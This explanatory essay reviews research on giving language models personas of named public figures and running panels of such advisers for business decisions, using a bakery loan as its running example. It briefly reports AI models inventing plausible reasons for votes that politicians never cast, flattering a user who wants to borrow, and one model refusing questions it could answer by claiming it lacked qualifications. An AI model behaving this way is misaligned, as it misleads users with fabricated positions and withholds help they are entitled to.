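**Outdated views.** Kazinnik and Sinclair's persona of Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, describes him as an inflation hawk by doctrine who nevertheless argued for rate cuts in 2026. A persona built on his older reputation would probably have favored higher rates. Their system gives the most weight to recent speeches to address this problem. When a prompt supplies only a name, the balance between old and new views depends on the model.

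A persona prompt can leave out private information that affects the named person's decisions. Kreutner and colleagues' personas almost never predicted abstentions. The researchers suggest that politicians sometimes abstain when their national party and their European group want different things, because both can affect their careers. The prompts did not describe these conflicts. Similarly, an investor's public letters leave out what he heard in private phone calls.

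**Model defaults.** Without a persona, the larger Llama and Qwen models supported 43 of the 47 proposals in the European Parliament. With personas, they were most accurate for the centre-left and centrist groups, whose votes were closest to that default. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with AI-written ones that argued the opposite, the far-left and far-right personas changed their votes much more often than those from the centre. The pattern is similar in *HEART-Bench*, where the models were right about the highly conscientious character 58% of the time and about the least conscientious one only 28%. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a model given more than 2,000 persona descriptions produced economic forecasts that were much more alike than those of human experts.

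### Borrowed authority

A real name also affects the people who read the advice. Kreutner and colleagues warn that their models wrote plausible reasons, with true details from a politician's life, for votes that the politician never cast. These details make the false position more convincing. The sycophancy that Zhang and colleagues found adds to the danger, because a Buffett persona can end up agreeing with an owner who wants to borrow.

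Researchers built the personas in these studies from speeches, voting records and Wikipedia, which are all public, so anyone can simulate a public figure. That person hasn't agreed to it, may never hear of it, and gets no chance to correct mistakes. The risk is fairly small while the name stays inside the bakery's prompt. It grows when the owner tells her bank that Buffett's method supports the loan, or when an employee presents a sentence from the memo as a quotation.

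She can avoid most of this by signing the memos "cautious adviser" and listing the rules and figures behind each recommendation. If a memo quotes Buffett, she should find the quotation in a published source or delete it. If the adviser is modeled on her shrewd uncle, she can ask him whether he minds.

### Testing a persona on held-out decisions

To find out whether a persona predicts a person's decisions, the owner needs decisions that played no part in writing it. She could proceed as follows:

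1. Collect dated decisions, including refusals. Then check who made them, since other managers make some of Berkshire's investments.
2. Use the older decisions to write the persona and its rules, and keep the later ones for the test.
3. Describe each test case using only what the person could have known that day. This is easy to get wrong. The Fed releases its meeting transcripts after about five years, and when Helm and Dassori dated them by the meeting and not by the release, their index's accuracy rose from 69% to 75%.
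4. Prefer decisions made after the model's training data ends. For older ones, ask the model what the person did without describing the case, and set aside any that it knows.
5. Run every case under the same conditions with the named persona, with a generic expert ("an experienced value investor"), with the person's rules but no name, and with no persona.

The results might look like this invented example with 60 decisions to buy or pass:

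| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always predict "pass" | 39 of 60 |
| No persona | 36 of 60 |
| Generic expert | 40 of 60 |
| Named persona | 42 of 60 |
| Rules without the name | 44 of 60 |

The named persona is right 70% of the time, which sounds respectable, but always predicting "pass" gets 65%. To compare two conditions, she should look only at the cases where one was right and the other wrong. If the named persona alone was right in b cases and the generic expert alone in c cases, then

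z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

With b = 7 and c = 5, z is about 0.6, far below the usual threshold of 1.96, so this test gives her no good reason to think Buffett's name adds anything to "an experienced value investor". The rules without the name did at least as well, and she can read and correct them.

Suitable cases for Buffett are running out. He stepped down as Berkshire's chief executive at the end of 2025, so training text from 2026 may already include nearly every major decision he made in that job. The obscure uncle is a better subject because his answers to new cases can't be in the training text. The owner can write 40 new loan cases and have the uncle decide them on paper before running the persona.

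She should also give him the same cases again a month later, because people don't always decide the same way twice. Kreutner and colleagues cite a study in which personas built from long interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. If the uncle repeats his decision in 34 of the 40 cases, a persona that matches him in 32 is close to the most she could expect.

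## Running a panel and judging whether it improves decisions

Suppose the uncle's persona agrees with the uncle in 32 of 40 cases. That makes it a good copy, but it helps the bakery only if the uncle's decisions are better than the agent's own. A panel of Buffett, Bezos and Estée Lauder personas might notice a problem with the loan that any one of them would miss, or all three might give the owner the same opinion.

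### One persona and the quality of the answer

Quality is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. Researchers at Wharton's Generative AI Labs gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Some prompts told the model to answer as an expert in the subject, while others told it to answer as an expert in something else, a layperson or a toddler. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, the expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy over a prompt with no persona. Matching the expert to the subject made little difference. The toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

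The researchers asked each question 25 times per model and prompt, so luck in single runs is unlikely to explain the result. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* reports one notable exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash. When given an expert persona unsuited to the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to answer questions it could have answered, saying it wasn't qualified. A bakery agent that plays a cosmetics founder might likewise decline to interpret a clause in the loan contract.

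Irrelevant personas can do more damage when a model has to act. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested three models on five kinds of agent task, using 23 personas that specified only a gender, an origin, a religion or a job. Scores on shell commands and database queries mostly moved by 2 to 5 percentage points. Scores on a strategic card game varied much more. DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 without a persona and 45.0 as someone from Africa. Some personas raised scores. DeepSeek-V3 went from 86% to 92% on household tasks as an Asian person.

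Cao and colleagues attribute such changes to stereotypes, but they assigned each persona in a short opening exchange, in which the assistant also promised to help, and the baseline omitted the whole exchange. In the card game, 17 of the 18 combinations of model and racial or geographic persona scored below the baseline, so the exchange may have caused part of the drop, whatever the persona. A placebo persona would have shown how much. The household scores move in steps of two points, as they would with 50 tasks, so a change of four points probably means a difference of two tasks.

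None of this shows whether a persona helps with strategy. A physics question has one right answer, and telling a model it is a physicist doesn't give it more knowledge of physics. The bakery loan question has several defensible answers, and answering it well depends largely on deciding what to consider, such as whether the landlord might sell or how much the owner minds being in debt. A persona can change which of these considerations the agent raises. The Wharton researchers give the example of a compliance officer and a sales executive, who flag different risks and opportunities. This is a reason to test personas on strategy, but it isn't evidence that they improve it.

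Part of every strategic decision is factual. If the shop would have $1,000 a month left after a bad year and the repayments are $9,000, no adviser's perspective changes those figures. The owner should have the agent do such calculations without a persona and give every adviser the same results.

### How a panel reaches a decision

In a typical panel, each adviser first writes an opinion without seeing the others'. The advisers then read and respond to one another's opinions, and the panel ends with a vote or a ruling by a chair.

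The Council of High Intelligence, an open-source add-on for coding agents, is an elaborate example. Gitpedia's *Council of high intelligence* (2026) lists its 18 named personas, from Aristotle and Sun Tzu to Charlie Munger and Nassim Taleb. In the full procedure, each member restates the question and suggests another way to frame it. The members then write separate analyses of up to 400 words. In the next round, each member has 300 words to challenge at least two others, and then 100 words to state a final position. The verdict begins with the questions the panel couldn't resolve.

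Research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on errors that AI forecasters share, gives a good reason to collect the first opinions separately. In that research, people's predictions became less varied, and their average less accurate, once they could see what others had predicted. The paper itself mainly examines a newer version of the problem, in which many people privately consult the same AI.

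The Council also tries to prevent premature agreement by requiring two members to argue the opposing side if more than 70% agree too early. This may uncover a neglected argument, but it makes the final debate hard to interpret. The owner should read the first-round opinions as well as the verdict, because she needs to know if 17 of 18 members initially thought the loan was a bad idea.

A vote takes little compute and is easy to check, but it requires the advisers to choose from the same list. If Buffett wants the cautious plan, Bezos wants the fast plan and Lauder wants a counter in a department store, each plan gets one vote and none wins. A chair can compare the advisers' reasons and combine their plans, but it is usually another model run with its own default policy.

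### One call, several calls or several models

The owner's original request, "Consult Warren Buffett, Jeff Bezos and Estée Lauder," normally produces all three opinions in a single pass. Because a model generates text one token at a time, Bezos's opinion depends on Buffett's, and whichever adviser comes first can influence how the others frame the decision.

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a single pass. In their benchmark, a model acts as a chief executive who moves money between business units. The same model also simulates the views of the finance, technology, operations and marketing executives, who have different priorities and private information. A program then scores the plan against ranges the researchers consider acceptable.

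Sometimes one adviser dominated the decision. In one scenario, a company had 8.2 months of cash left and heavy debts. The marketing chief wanted to move 20–25% of resources to a growing unit, while the finance chief warned that a large shift could trigger a review by the lenders. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21% and scored 54 out of 100. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12%, put off the rest and scored 85. Excessive caution was a more common failure, affecting 21 of the 65 plans.

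Dai and colleagues conclude that models which engage more with conflicting advice act less boldly, but their average scores don't obviously support this. The two models that integrated the advice best also had the best boldness scores, and across all five models the integration and boldness scores have a correlation of 0.86. However, the boldness score measures whether the size of the shift suited the company, which isn't quite the same as how boldly the model acted. Each model ran each scenario once, and every run included the advisers, so the benchmark can't show whether having them helped.

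Separate calls prevent the first adviser's opinion from shaping the second's, but they cost more, and advisers running on the same model still share its knowledge and tendencies. The Council therefore spreads its members across models from different companies and assigns opposed pairs, such as Socrates and Feynman, to different models. If the user has access only to Claude, every member runs on Claude.

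Andrej Karpathy's LLM Council uses no personas. Several models answer a question and rank one another's answers, and a chairman model writes the final response, according to Language Log's *LLM Council*. The descriptions of this council and the 18-persona council explain how they work but don't test whether either improves decisions.

### A panel of famous traders

No published trial seems to have given an agent a panel of named people and compared its strategy with that of the same agent without one. The nearest is a trading experiment in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its system, FinPanel, first gives a recruiter model statistics on how much a stock's price tends to move, but not on whether it rose or fell. The recruiter then names six real traders whose styles suit the stock. For Tesla it chose Paul Tudor Jones, Jesse Livermore, Jim Simons, George Soros,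 Nassim Taleb and Warren Buffett.

Every trading day, six separate calls to a model receive the same prices, news and company filings. Each prompt begins with "You ARE" and the persona's name, without a biography. Each persona gives a reason and a recommendation to buy, sell or hold. A manager, which is another call to the same model, reads the reasons and a record of each persona's past recommendations, and makes the decision. The portfolio holds either the stock or cash.

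Yang and colleagues tested this on eight US stocks in 2025. The model, gpt-oss-120b, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so it couldn't have learned the 2025 results in training. The table gives average returns for the year and the average of each stock's largest fall from a peak. FinMem is an earlier trading agent that stores past events and trades in memory. The version tested here started with an empty memory.

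| Set-up | Return | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Buy each stock and hold it | 21.3% | 28.3% |
| FinMem, starting without memories | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| Six traders chosen for each stock | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| Eight traders chosen for each stock | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| One trader chosen for each stock | 9.5% | 24.1% |
| Four traders chosen for each stock | 9.0% | 22.5% |
| The same six traders for every stock | 7.2% | 25.1% |

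The names produced different advice. In the first half of the year, the six personas disagreed on 77% of days, and between them made all three calls on 30%. At least one persona never recommended buying its stock, which may be action collapse.

The main finding is that panels chosen for each stock returned more than twice as much as a fixed panel. The difference in membership was fairly small, since the two kinds of panel shared four of their six traders on average. Tesla alone accounts for 44% of the gap in returns. A paired test across the eight stocks gives a t of about 1.9, below the roughly 2.4 needed for significance. The results by panel size are also erratic, with panels of six doing much better than panels of four or eight. It is hard to see why adding a seventh and eighth trader should do so much harm.

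Averaged over the eight stocks and before trading costs, the manager's rulings earned 15.5%, while a majority vote of the same six personas would have earned 11.8%. The median persona would have earned 12.8% trading alone, so voting did no better than following a typical panel member. The manager's advantage over the vote came largely from Tesla and Boeing, and the vote would have earned more on four of the eight stocks.

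Every panel in the trial had named advisers, so we can't tell whether the names helped. Six advisers with labels such as "trend follower", or six plain runs of the model, might have done as well. Buying and holding earned more than any of the panels. FinPanel had smaller losses along the way, but it held cash on about a third of days, which would reduce both losses and gains in a year when all eight stocks rose.

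### Why five advisers can be worth one

A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. Suppose that n advisers estimate next year's sales, that each one's error has variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the errors were independent, the average of k advisers would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the panel is worth:

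k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With five advisers and a correlation of 0.8, k is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. At the same correlation, k would be 1.23 for all 18 members of the Council and could not exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a panel of any size. If the correlation were 0.3, k would be 2.3 for five advisers.

The formula covers only random scatter. If every adviser overestimates sales by 10%, so does the average, however many there are.

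Votes follow the same logic. If five independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they always agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time, so the owner pays for four extra opinions that don't improve accuracy. If they are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

Personas on one model can make the same errors because they all use the same weights. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which deliberation made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups that used a single model. It also describes an easier remedy, giving each adviser different evidence. For the bakery, one adviser could study the accounts, another the lease and a third the rival's prices. Someone would then have to combine the findings, since the adviser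 with the lease wouldn't know whether the shop could afford a higher rent.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested how best to divide five forecasts per question among five forecasting systems based on different models. The 113 yes-or-no questions were about events in 2025. The best team took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok ranked third in accuracy by itself, but the best team without it scored 1.7 points lower on a scale where 100 is perfect. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so alike that one could nearly replace the other.

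An identity explains why a less accurate but unusual forecaster can help. If p̄ is the average of the forecasts pᵢ, and the outcome y is 1 or 0, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

Suppose two advisers give the new shop a 90% and a 50% chance of success, and it succeeds. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 from the mean of 0.7, so their disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.04. The squared error of the mean forecast is 0.13 minus 0.04, or 0.09. Disagreement therefore reduces the mean forecast's error only relative to the advisers' average error. An eccentric adviser who is usually wrong increases both the disagreement and the average error.

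Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, so the reported gains are probably too high. They also didn't test personas, but their result suggests that an owner who can make five calls should consider using different models before trying different named personas.

### Five varied agents against five clones

Jozefiak (2026), in *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, compared five agents with varied roles to five identical agents. Both groups used Claude Opus 5 with the same tools and budget. Three of the varied agents specialised in Hacker News, Reddit and X. A fourth studied the history of trends, and the fifth judged each post without any recent information. The clones worked from one general theory of why posts spread. The roles were described without using famous names.

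Each morning, the agents saw 30 new posts and estimated the chance that each would become popular within 48 hours. A program later checked the outcomes and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better. Jozefiak wrote down the scoring rules and the possible conclusions before he began.

On the first night, the varied agents gave different reasons but nearly the same forecasts. On 26 of the 30 posts, all five probabilities fell within 0.05 of one another. The average correlation between two agents' forecasts was 0.909 in the varied group and 0.959 among the clones. If their errors correlated as strongly as their forecasts, the varied group would have been equivalent to 1.08 independent agents and the clones to 1.03. The explanations alone would have made the varied agents look like five different experts, and Jozefiak caught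 the similarity only because he had planned to check the correlations.

Over the 14 nights, the varied agents did come to reason differently. Their pooled Brier score was better than the clones' (0.0225 compared with 0.0275), and they did better on nine nights. But if the two groups were equally good, the varied one would still do better on at least nine nights about 21% of the time.

The more serious problem was that a constant forecast, which gives every post the same probability, tied with both groups. Jozefiak blames a base rate he had made up, which was wrong by a factor of 15. Low Brier scores are easy to get when the event is rare. If 2% of posts become popular, an agent that says 2% every time scores 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 without distinguishing one post from another. Because neither group demonstrated any skill, the trial couldn't show much about the value of varied advisers. It also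 shows that a false number in everyone's instructions can matter more than the differences between the advisers.

### What discussion and a chair can change

When advisers discuss a question, they can correct one another or give in to one another. *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), an early study of this, used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now a very old model. The study gave groups of five agents different nationalities and had them debate questions from international opinion polls. Each agent also answered privately before and after the debate.

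The agent that spoke first had an outsized influence on the group's final answer. It often changed its opinion before anyone else had spoken, apparently because the prompt mentioned who else was taking part. When one agent disagreed with four others, it changed its private answer 53% of the time, but members of the majority in the same groups changed theirs 46% of the time, so many of these changes had little to do with being outnumbered.

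Telling agents to stand firm in debates seemed to backfire. They spoke as a different nationality from their own in 3.1% of messages, compared with 0.3% when they were told to collaborate. Newer models may well stay in character more reliably. The owner can still avoid some of these problems by collecting opinions separately and changing the order of speakers between runs.

The chair can have more influence than the discussion. In Bai and colleagues' simulated surgery department, an autocratic chair made repeated runs agree much more often, mainly because it nearly always chose to operate now. Bai and colleagues describe this as trading noise for bias. For a numerical decision, the trade follows from

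mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the decisions. Suppose the ideal loan for the bakery is $100,000. Without a persona, the chair's requests average $100,000 with a standard deviation of $40,000. A Bezos chair asks for an average of $160,000 with a standard deviation of only $10,000. Measured in thousands of dollars, the mean squared error is 1,600 in the first case and 3,600 + 100 = 3,700 in the second. The Bezos chair looks far more dependable, but its error is more than twice as large.

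Identical rulings across runs can make an uncertain case look clear, as one of the surgical cases shows. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his record contained two possible causes: pressure on the spinal cord in his neck and a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation in all three and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real surgeons also did that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse, and he later received a shunt to drain the fluid.

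A chair can invite objections without acting on them. With a consultative chair, the deputy's objections rose from 3.4 to 6.2 per run, partly because the discussions lasted longer. The chair chose to operate now in 52% of runs, against 57% without a persona, a difference well within chance. The study had only 20 cases, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

How a warning is presented to the chair may matter more. Bai and colleagues' software gave the chair a list of the most important warning signs to answer, and the chair without a persona acted on 96% of them. Across all warning signs, including those that appeared only in the transcript, it left half unaddressed. The listed signs were also more serious, so the difference can't all be attributed to the list. Even so, the bakery owner could easily have her software collect the advisers' objections and require the chair to answer each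 one.

### The case for a panel

The calculations about correlated error apply when a panel combines estimates or votes. When a panel is used to find objections, the advisers don't need to be right on average, as long as the owner can recognise a good question and ignore the bad ones. Even if four of five advisers produce nothing useful, a question from the fifth about what happens when the lease ends in two years may save her business.

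Engelland gives an example from his colleague Zafar Khan, who built two AI personas with the outlooks of a technology chief and a finance chief. Khan showed both the news that Eaton Corporation was buying a cooling company for $9.5 billion. The technology persona explained why AI data centres would need the cooling. The finance persona questioned whether the price made sense and asked what was driving the demand. An executive who had read only the technology persona's analysis might not have thought to ask about the price.

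This may not have required two personas. Khan might have got the same questions by asking one model for the strongest financial objection to the deal, and Engelland doesn't report comparing the two approaches.

Engelland uses the case of Krafton, a South Korean games company, to warn against relying on a single adviser. Its chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid a $250 million payment, followed the resulting plan and lost in court. Krafton's head of corporate development had already told him that the idea wouldn't work and would invite a lawsuit. Since he responded to a good objection by looking for another answer, a panel might not have stopped him.

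A randomised experiment suggests that the benefit also depends on the user. *Beyond Black Boxes* tested a system of three cooperating agents that helps people reason about strategy, comparing 976 managers who had this system, GPT-4o or no AI. It reports that experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident, while highly educated managers gained confidence but not quality. This is only indirect evidence, because the agents were parts of a reasoning procedure, not a panel of characters, but it suggests asking managers how confident they are as well as grading their strategies.

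### A fair comparison

A panel has an unfair advantage over a single answer because it uses far more computing. With all 18 members, the Council's three main rounds can produce 18 × 800 = 14,400 words. If every member reads all the other first-round analyses, that adds 122,400 words of input. A single model with the same amount of computing could draft several plans, criticize each one and check its arithmetic.

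The bakery owner should therefore fix a budget, such as six calls per decision and the same total number of words, and spend it in different ways:

| Condition | First five calls | Sixth call |
|---|---|---|
| Named panel | Five famous advisers, one per call | A chair without a persona decides |
| Described panel | A lender, a landlord, a baker, an accountant and a competitor | The same chair decides |
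| Repeated model | Five runs with the names removed | The same chair decides |
| Plain options | One call for four different plans, then one call to criticise each plan | The same chair decides |
| Mixed models | Five different models without personas | The same chair decides |

If the named panel beats the repeated model but not the described one, the variety of outlooks probably helps, rather than the characters' fame. If plain options do as well as either panel, she can get the same benefit without any characters. The mixed models show whether she should spend her money on different models instead. The first four conditions should all use the same model.

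She also needs an outcome to score. Past loans show only how the plan a business chose turned out. If a shop borrowed and survived, nobody knows how it would have done with the cautious plan. She can avoid this problem by scoring each condition's forecasts of the known outcome, such as the chance that a particular shop missed a repayment within two years. A simulated bakery would let her score the choices themselves, but the results would depend on how realistic the simulation is.

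Given Jozefiak's experience, the comparison should also include a constant forecast. If 10% of the shops missed a repayment, forecasting 10% for every shop gives a Brier score of 0.09. A panel that scores 0.08 has reduced that error by 11%, and one that scores 0.10 has done worse than the constant forecast. She should use shops that the models can't have read about and compare the conditions shop by shop, because some loans are much easier to judge than others.

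Objections need a separate score. An accountant could read the objections from all five conditions in random order, without knowing which condition produced each one, and mark which are correct and important. The owner would first list the problems she already knew about, so that only new ones count toward the panel's score. She should also count false alarms. A panel that must disagree will produce many objections, and if she has to check 30 of them to find one that matters, she may do better with a shorter list from a single model.
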